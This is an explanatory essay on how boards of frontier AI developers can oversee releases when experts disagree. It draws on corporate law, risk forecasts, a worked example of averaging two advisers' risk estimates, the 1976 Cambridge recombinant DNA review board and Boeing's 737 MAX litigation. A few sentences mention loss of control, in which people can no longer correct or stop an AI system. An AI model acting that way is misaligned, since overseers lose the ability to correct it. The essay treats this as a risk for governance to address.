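# Board oversight of frontier AI development when experts disagree about capabilities

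## What boards do, and what expert disagreement changes

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company or nonprofit. It appoints the chief executive and oversees management, the executives who run the organisation day to day. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, boards and similar bodies oversee the development of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. These bodies have to approve, delay or stop systems when the people who know those systems best disagree about their abilities and dangers. Most of those people work for the company that the body oversees.

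Directors in other industries also decide matters outside their expertise. Few members of an airline's board could inspect an engine, but they can oversee engine safety because there is a long record of past failures, engineers agree on how to measure wear, and the airline can pay an outside firm to check what its mechanics report. The board of a frontier AI developer has much less of this to rely on.

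### Directors and their duties

Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the usual rules for boards. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose. This means they must inform themselves before deciding and put the organisation ahead of their own interests. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that judges defer to the business decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully.

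According to H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a page in an open legal casebook, the law also protects directors who rely reasonably and in good faith on reports from officers or other experts, because a board cannot be expected to verify every detail. Directors must make sure that news of the company's gravest risks can reach them, but they may generally believe the reports they receive.

A board often has little choice but to rely on executives. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors work part-time and get their information from executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. This creates an information asymmetry, in which executives know more than the board and control what it sees. The asymmetry is worse on technical subjects. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY, cited in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's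 *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI. The survey covered directors of companies in general, most of which buy AI rather than build it.

Whose interests a board may put first depends on the organisation's legal form. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation can weigh the interests of employees or the public only to the extent that this benefits stockholders financially, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC, as is the company through which OpenAI does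 business.

On July 29, 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no Revlon duty, which requires directors selling control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports that this was the court's first written decision on the question. The case concerned a sale, not a product, but its reasoning suggests that a PBC board that gave up revenue for safety would be in a stronger legal position than an ordinary board, though it would not have to make that choice. Delaware's statute gives the affected public no right to sue over how directors balance its interests against stockholders', and an informed director with no personal interest satisfies the statute with any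 decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission, and a state attorney general, rather than investors, enforces those duties. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's PBC, is a nonprofit. The board of such a nonprofit may legally shut down a profitable product if the mission requires it. But it relies for information on executives and staff who hold stakes in the business it controls, and its wider legal freedom does not improve that information.

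### Ordinary risk management

Companies have an established routine for assessing risk. Staff first compile a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, with a priority, an owner and a plan for each risk. They then estimate how likely each event is and how much it would cost, and multiply the two. This description of a risk register comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

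A food company that worries about contaminated batches can estimate its losses from its records. If it has about one recall every ten years and each costs $30 million, the expected loss is $3 million a year. Equipment that costs $1 million a year and prevents half of all recalls would save $1.5 million a year, so the company would buy it. When the figures are rougher, staff place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

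The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. For example, it might tolerate a recall every ten years but no deaths. Management compares the risks in the risk register with that appetite. If a risk exceeds it, managers add controls, buy insurance or give up the activity.

All of this depends on honest reporting, and the three lines model is the standard way of getting it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reissued the model in July 2026 with boards as its main audience (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026) describes the three roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Business units, the first line, own the risks and run the daily controls. A risk function, the second line, supplies expertise and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, makes no management decisions and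 reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the food company, plant managers clean the machines, a food safety department sets the standard and inspects, and the auditors tell the directors how far to trust both. Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who reports how large the risk is, from the chief audit executive, who reports how reliable that assessment is.

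*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argued for applying this model to AI companies, partly to help their boards oversee management. Schuett later found no public evidence that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or a board risk committee. Some have since reorganised their oversight. But even a complete set of lines would rest on four assumptions that the food company never has to think about.

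The food company has ten years of data on its own recalls, as well as data on other firms' recalls. Many risks from frontier AI have no precedent, so developers rely on forecasts. The food company and its critics also agree on measures, such as a laboratory's count of bacteria per gram, much as a financial auditor checks accounts against a published standard. In AI, Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified assurances of reliability that mature safety-critical industries often demand.

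The company's losses are also limited, since at worst it goes bankrupt and its owners lose what they invested. The harm from a severe AI failure could fall mostly on people who own no shares, and nobody knows how large it could be. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives little guidance when the likelihood is tiny and unknown and the impact has no agreed limit, because the result could be almost any number.

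A food company can hire independent experts, and a rival laboratory can test the same batch in an afternoon. But a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so outsiders cannot build a second one to check the developer's results. The strongest models are also often available only inside the company.

None of this affects a company that only uses AI. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI to a committee, often audit or governance, according to Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues in *Recent Developments for Directors*. The risks they list, such as leaks, lawsuits and embarrassment, fit well enough in a risk register. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article compares AI risk with credit risk, which a good bank prices and covers with reserves. That is sensible advice for a bank that installs a chatbot, but a frontier developer has no equivalent of a loan book from which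 to price its risk.

### The dispute in late 2026

Some questions that experts argued about a few years ago are now settled. By December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

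Progress has also been fast by experts' standards. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was an hour and a half on April 20, 2026, and three hours and six minutes on May 8. The Forecasting Research Institute was polling its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in those same weeks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means most of the year's predicted progress had happened before the survey closed.

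Experts still disagree about where this leads, and the most important question is how soon AI will do AI research with no people involved. Some experts believe that AI that improves AI would set off an explosion of capabilities, while others doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* set out to examine this mechanism. The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work, give a sense of the spread. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat most professionals in every desk occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it does come, the median expert's middle estimate for its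 arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

Heads of AI companies have talked of much earlier dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those warnings. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That question was settled within about a year, when one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved. A single event cannot show that a 60% forecast was wrong, but it gives a director some reason to wonder whether the panel's other dates are also too late.

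A second open question is whether alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, will keep pace with capability. A UN scientific panel (2026) warned in July that current safeguards cannot keep up. The worst outcome under discussion is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful actions. Some experts think this is likely enough that preparation is needed now. Bengio and colleagues report that others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

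In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years of starting. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Median expert's estimate of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
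| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Other surveys give figures that look much higher, partly because they count smaller disasters. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 experts. According to the summary *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, while LEAP's question required more than 800 million deaths. A board that hears "10%" from two advisers should ask each what event the number describes.

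Medians also don't show how much forecasts vary. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a board that chose the right expert would therefore face a wide range of possible outcomes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, reject much of the framing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and only as fast as organisations could learn to use them. On this view, impressive laboratory results lead only slowly to power over the world, and people can keep control by familiar means such as audits and limits on access. They also think that estimates of the chance of extinction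 are too unreliable to guide policy. Bengio and colleagues cite survey data in which AI spread through the United States faster than the personal computer or the internet had. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count occasional users along with people who rely on AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute their argument, which is mainly about deployment. Directors who accept it could treat most releases as ordinary product decisions.

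### Measurement, forecasts and acceptable risk

People in this dispute may be disagreeing about three different things. One is the measurement of what a given model can do today. Two evaluators may get different results because one gave the model better tools or more time. Further testing can usually narrow the gap if the tests are sound, though ensuring that they are is a separate problem.

Forecasts are harder, because two people can accept the same test result and draw opposite conclusions from it. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute after seeing that measurements of how well AI does AI research were improving while experts still disagreed about what they implied. Data can move forecasts to some extent. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths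 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Evidence has done much less to resolve disagreement on the largest questions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a 2024 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved far towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

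People would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable even if forecasts were perfect. Suppose two directors agree that a release carries a 1% chance of disaster. One would accept this for the sake of medical discoveries, and the other would refuse because the people at risk never consented. Experiments can't settle this disagreement because it is about values. Companies often leave the level of risk they accept implicit, and some define it in terms of marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. A company that uses this standard can accept more danger each time a rival releases a dangerous model. Whether it should do so is also a question of values, so a board that responds by ordering more tests only postpones the decision.

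### Two advisers and one decision

A board's decision can depend on how it combines conflicting advice. For example, a company is ready to release a model, and one adviser puts the chance of severe failure at 0.1% while another puts it at 10%. Failure would cost 1,000 units. A delay would cost 20 units and remove the risk. Delay has the lower expected cost when the chance of failure exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%, so the first adviser's estimate favors release and the second's favors delay.

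The board could average the two estimates, but its decision would then depend on which average it used. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the board should delay. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are about 0.001 for the sanguine adviser and 0.111 for the worried one. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives about 0.0105, which is a probability of about 1.04%, so the board should release.

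| Estimate | Chance of failure | Expected loss from release | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanguine adviser | 0.1% | 1 | Release |
| Worried adviser | 10% | 100 | Delay |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 50.5 | Delay |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 10.4 | Release |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the advisers is right and the board has no idea which. However, it hardly responds to the lower estimate. If the optimistic adviser said 0.001% instead, the mean would still be 5.00%. The geometric mean treats both estimates as noisy readings of one underlying figure. Unlike the arithmetic mean, it also gives the same result whether the advisers combine their views before or after they all learn a new fact. Its weakness is that one very confident optimist can lower it sharply. The same change to 0.001% would cut it to about 0.11%, and an estimate of zero would make it zero.

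The problem is not peculiar to invented numbers. The two camps in the 2024 project, at 20% and 0.12%, have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.7%. These too lie on either side of 2%. (They concern a whole century, of course, and not a single release.)

If the board thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right and has no further information, it delays, at a cost of 20 units. A test that showed which adviser is right would have a 50% chance of favoring the optimistic one, in which case the company would release at an expected loss of 1. Otherwise it would delay at a cost of 20. The expected cost with the test is therefore 10.5, so the board should pay up to 9.5 units for it. This is nearly half the cost of the delay, even though the test would not show whether the failure will happen. An unreliable test would be worth less, and one designed by either adviser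 might be worth nothing.

The assumption that a delay removes all the risk is optimistic. With the arithmetic mean, delay is still worthwhile if it removes at least 40% of the risk. A few months' delay might achieve that if engineers use the time to fix a known fault, but it probably won't if they don't know what to fix.

### Safety frameworks and who judges the evidence

AI developers have tried to make such decisions in advance by writing safety frameworks, policies that say which capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level requires. The levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt are called capability thresholds. A framework might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add protections,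 such as filters and checks on users, before release, and must stop if those protections are inadequate. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens at each threshold.

Thresholds appeal to boards because directors who could never agree on the chance of a catastrophe may be able to agree on whether a model passed a test, a question that evidence can do more to settle. But somebody still has to decide where to put the threshold, and that choice involves a forecast and a judgement about acceptable risk. Test results can also be unclear. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The developers treated doubt as a reason for precaution, but they also decided for themselves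 that the precautions were enough.

The central problem for a board is that the people best able to judge the evidence produced it and have a stake in the outcome. Schuett notes that a model's developers often run its evaluations during training. Because they want to ship the model, they may play down worrying results without meaning to. A pause would be extremely costly, which also gives them a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Safety researchers have interests too, since their budgets and standing grow with the danger. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A director who doubts management's reports can ask for a second opinion, but most people qualified to give one work for the company or a competitor, and the rest need the company's permission to examine the model.

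## Cambridge, 1976: citizens judge a dispute among biologists

In the summer of 1976 the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could carry out experiments that some of Harvard's own biologists thought dangerous. The councillors were laypeople, and the scientists who advised them contradicted each other. The council asked a panel of residents to study the matter, and after about four months they reached a unanimous answer. Unlike a board of directors, the council could not appoint or dismiss anyone at Harvard, but it could stop the research because Massachusetts cities have broad powers to protect public health.

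### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They often grow it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some colleagues feared that *E. coli* carrying the virus's genes could give people cancer, and Berg cancelled the experiment, as Time's *Doomsday* recounts.

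In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria.

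About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy, describes the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. On the last morning, only four or five participants voted against a statement that let work restart under safeguards but ruled out some experiments. The next day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

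The conference participants knew more about genes than about epidemics. When one of them asked which members of the plasmid panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the panel admitted that they probably all had too little experience. The conference never formally discussed an open letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone.

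The NIH committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, then drafted fuller guidelines, which the agency released on June 23, 1976. They combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with few restrictions, to P4, the most secure. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses unlikely to spread to people if they escaped. The guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, but not private companies.

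### Harvard's laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in its biology building. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting about the plan in the classified section of a local newspaper. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), a history of the rules around Boston, the notice mentioned research on cells, tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. Cambridge's city manager saw no need for the city to get involved, since nobody had raised a health issue.

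The council learned of the dispute from dissenting scientists and the press. Worried biologists invited a councillor to watch a Harvard committee review the project. On June 8 a weekly newspaper, the Boston Phoenix, ran a cover story on biohazards at Harvard, which reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci through one of his secretaries. Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called public hearings. In the film transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the scientists' abbreviations.

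Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist, and Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at NIH, defended the research. Ruth Hubbard of Harvard, Jonathan King of MIT, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, opposed it. Berg and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the work.

Biologists at Asilomar had already listed three dangers. A foreign gene might make a bacterium produce a toxin, it might make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA might leave the bacterium and infect a plant or animal. Opponents warned of specific accidents, such as *E. coli* producing insulin inside people's guts, in a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). At a debate recorded in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*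 (1976), an opponent said that a change to one amino acid in a protein takes about six million years to become normal in a species. Researchers might now make whole new proteins overnight, the opponent argued, and other living things would have no time to adjust.

Supporters replied that the NIH guidelines were strict enough for conjectural dangers. Singer said in March 1977 that no experiment had given any sign of producing a hazardous organism. She also said that experts disagreed because nobody could accurately describe the probability or nature of the hazards. The dispute was therefore mainly about forecasts, though residents also asked who should bear the risk. Vellucci asked why the work could not be done in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area instead of in one of the country's most crowded cities.

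On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It later extended the moratorium by another three months. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### A jury of residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in an August letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had decided against a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also ruled out a panel of scientists because they were the people in dispute, most had already made up their minds, and those who wanted to do the experiments had an interest in controlling them. Sullivan therefore wanted partisans to testify before the panel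 rather than sit on it.

He chose nine residents, with the city's health commissioner as chair. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day. One member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was not strictly neutral because he was sympathetic to Science for the People.

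The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval and could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their biohazard committees. Sullivan's letter gave it no power to compel an answer, and its findings were only advice to the health commissioner.

The members met twice a week. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how they ran the proceedings like a trial, acting as the jury and cross-examining experts from both sides. This method suits overseers who lack technical training. A layperson who cannot check a claim about plasmids can put it to a scientist who disagrees and see whether the scientist can rebut it. If the scientist concedes the point,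 the layperson can rely on it with some confidence. But cross-examination cannot supply knowledge that neither side has, and in 1976 there was a good deal that neither side knew.

The board began with the standard that the research be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", but its January 1977 report did not claim that the research met it. According to *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from that February, the board concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. It still recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra precautions. In effect, the members were now asking which conditions would make the remaining doubt tolerable.

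The council passed an ordinance by nine votes to none on February 7, 1977, and even Vellucci voted for it. The text of City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applies the NIH guidelines to all such experiments in the city, whoever pays for them. Many of its additions correspond closely to what the opponents feared:

| Feared problem | Local rule |
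|---|---|
| Altered bacteria survive outside the laboratory | P3 work must use weakened host organisms that NIH has certified |
| Bacteria settle in a worker's gut | Institutions must try to monitor workers' intestinal bacteria |
| An infection resists treatment | Institutions must test the organisms against common antibiotics |
| An early case goes unnoticed | Institutions must investigate unusual illnesses and report them to the city |

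The ordinance banned any riskier work. It also set up a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee, which could visit laboratories and had to create a way for staff to report violations. Each university's own biohazard committee had to include a member from outside the institution. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, scientists still needed the city committee's approval to use the lower level.

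### Tests of the feared hazards

Most of the evidence that changed expert opinion came after the board had reported. In April 1977 Szeto, Hamer and colleagues published *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*. They joined the plant virus's DNA to a plasmid and grew it in *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the DNA faithfully, but the copies did not infect test plants.

Later that year, participants at a conference in Falmouth considered the fear that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, and concluded that this was not a serious hazard. Fredrickson notes that a working group had made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to reflect on them. So some of the change in opinion came from having more time to think about existing arguments.

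*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) examined what the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, could do by itself. When injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus, though the average infective dose was still only between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected. This was reassuring about DNA that leaks from dead bacteria in the gut, but less so about a cut from a contaminated needle. The experiment used purified DNA, so it did not test what living bacteria would do if they kept copying viral genes inside an animal.

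By 1978 American laboratories had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant molecules, and signers of the 1974 letter had sharply lowered their estimate of the danger. NIH held a public meeting in December 1977 on relaxing its guidelines and relaxed them at the end of 1978. Harvard had just finished its P3 laboratory when the city's committee inspected it in October 1978, and The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported at the time that the university's time and money might have been wasted.

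### Why it worked, and the objections

The board managed to reach a decision that both camps could accept while the facts were still unknown, although it did not foresee these results. Several circumstances helped it reach that decision.

The opponents were biologists who could challenge Ptashne on technical points and did not work for the laboratory under review. The two sides disagreed publicly, at hearings, in newspapers and at rival booths in a Cambridge market, and both could read the same journals and federal guidelines. The board of an AI company can call on far fewer outside experts like these.

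Researchers could also study the hazard in small pieces, with a few micrograms of DNA and some mice. An AI developer can similarly test whether a model helps a novice with one step of a dangerous procedure. It is much less clear what a small, safe experiment on loss of control would involve, or how far its results would apply to a stronger model.

Finally, the residents had nothing to gain from approval. The board wrote in its report that its broad membership had kept out the "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities would lose money or researchers if the city banned the work. Company directors can't set such losses aside so easily, because they have a duty to the company that would suffer them.

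Laypeople at this kind of hearing may reward the better speakers. Cambridge Day writes that the scientists who favored the research had the more polished argument, but that the existing data also supported them. Wald, who was on the losing side, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. Their praise is good evidence that the hearings were fair, but it doesn't show that the board got the biology right.

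Others thought the question was too narrow. The board wrote in its report that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its charge. Science for the People thought safety could not be separated so neatly from the question of who controlled the research, and Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, objected to leaving technical disputes to supposedly neutral experts who had careers at stake. Singer replied that the wider questions deserved a wider forum than a review of laboratory safety. That is reasonable for those questions, but the narrow remit also left out the danger to public health from deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, says that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored people who might misuse the technique on purpose.

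Church also thinks the fear of accidents was overblown, and many biologists said so at the time. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge forbade research that NIH allowed. Some Harvard scientists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unmoved, and suggested that if safe enough organisms did not exist, biologists had a reason to create them. Fredrickson, who did not oppose the research, warns against judging the precautions of 1975 by the fact that no disaster followed, since nobody could have known then that none would. Singer thought the delay was also useful because it gave scientists time to evaluate new results before going further.

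The rules did not drive the industry away either. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already had its dispute over recombinant DNA research, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. By then the oversight had nearly lapsed. The biohazards committee had lost too many members to act, and Biogen's enquiry revealed that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the recombinant DNA rules by mistake. According to Scheffler, Biogen worked with the city to restore and extend them. The city now had a stake in the outcome too, because it wanted jobs and tax revenue. In 1982, before a vote on another company's laboratory, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

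## Boeing: what the law expects of directors

Boeing's directors oversaw the risk of plane crashes, which everyone understood, whereas the Cambridge panel had to judge a hazard that nobody had ever observed. The directors could also draw on decades of accident records and a federal regulator. After two Boeing planes crashed within five months, shareholders sued the directors, and the case became a leading test of what Delaware law requires from a board that depends on other people's expertise.

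### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after take-off. The accidents killed 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

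The shareholders brought a derivative suit, which lets shareholders pursue a company's claim because directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Any money recovered goes to the company. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and this case never reached trial. Her opinion therefore describes the plaintiffs' version of events, although they took much of it from Boeing's own records.

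According to the 2021 opinion, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required executives to report on it. There was also no process for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the Lion Air crash, executives assured the board that the MAX was safe. The directors accepted this without investigating it themselves, and the planes kept flying until the second crash.

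The regulator also depended on Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it delegates part of that work to "engineers who work at Boeing on behalf of the FAA" (The Columbian, *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*). These engineers know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

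Boeing also admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 it agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, as Zurn (2026) recounts in her opinion in a later case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. So a director who was reassured by the FAA's approval was partly relying on what Boeing itself had told the FAA.

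### The duty of oversight

The legal test comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. An older ruling had suggested that directors could trust their staff until something made them suspicious. In *Caremark*, the Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Lawyers still call claims of failed oversight "Caremark claims".

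The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2006). Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. The court upheld the dismissal because the bank had a reporting system, even though that system had failed. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a law firm's note, predicted that the ruling would comfort directors who feared liability for wrongdoing they didn't know about.

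After *Stone*, directors may be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up but deliberately stopped monitoring it or ignored red flags. Red flags are clear warnings that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster. In either case, the plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Gross negligence is not enough. The distinction matters because a company's charter can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and the court in *Stone* treated bad faith as a form of disloyalty.

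For years almost every such claim failed, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in the company's products had killed three people, forced it to recall everything it sold and nearly bankrupted it, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and nothing in the minutes suggested that executives had told it about earlier positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court did not accept this as evidence of board oversight, since managers can deal with inspectors without the directors hearing about it.

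The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. Directors have wide freedom to design a reporting system, but it has to cover the risk on which the company's survival depends. In 2021, Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing and aircraft safety. She held that the shareholders had a plausible claim on both grounds: that the board had no system for overseeing safety, and that it had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash.

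### The settlement and the door plug

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the directors admitted no wrongdoing and that their insurers would pay the full amount. Up to $29.7 million would go to the shareholders' lawyers and the rest to Boeing. The payment does not seem much of a deterrent to future directors, since insurers covered it.

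The other terms dealt with how the board got its information. Boeing agreed to keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate, publish yearly safety reports and have at least three directors with relevant expertise. It also agreed to create an ombudsperson for the engineers who do the FAA's certification work. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the shareholders' law firms, the ombudsperson reports to Boeing's Chief Aerospace Safety Officer. The engineers' complaints therefore still had to pass through an executive to reach the directors.

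By the time of Boeing's next serious accident, the board worked very differently:

| | Before the 2018 crash | Before the 2024 accident |
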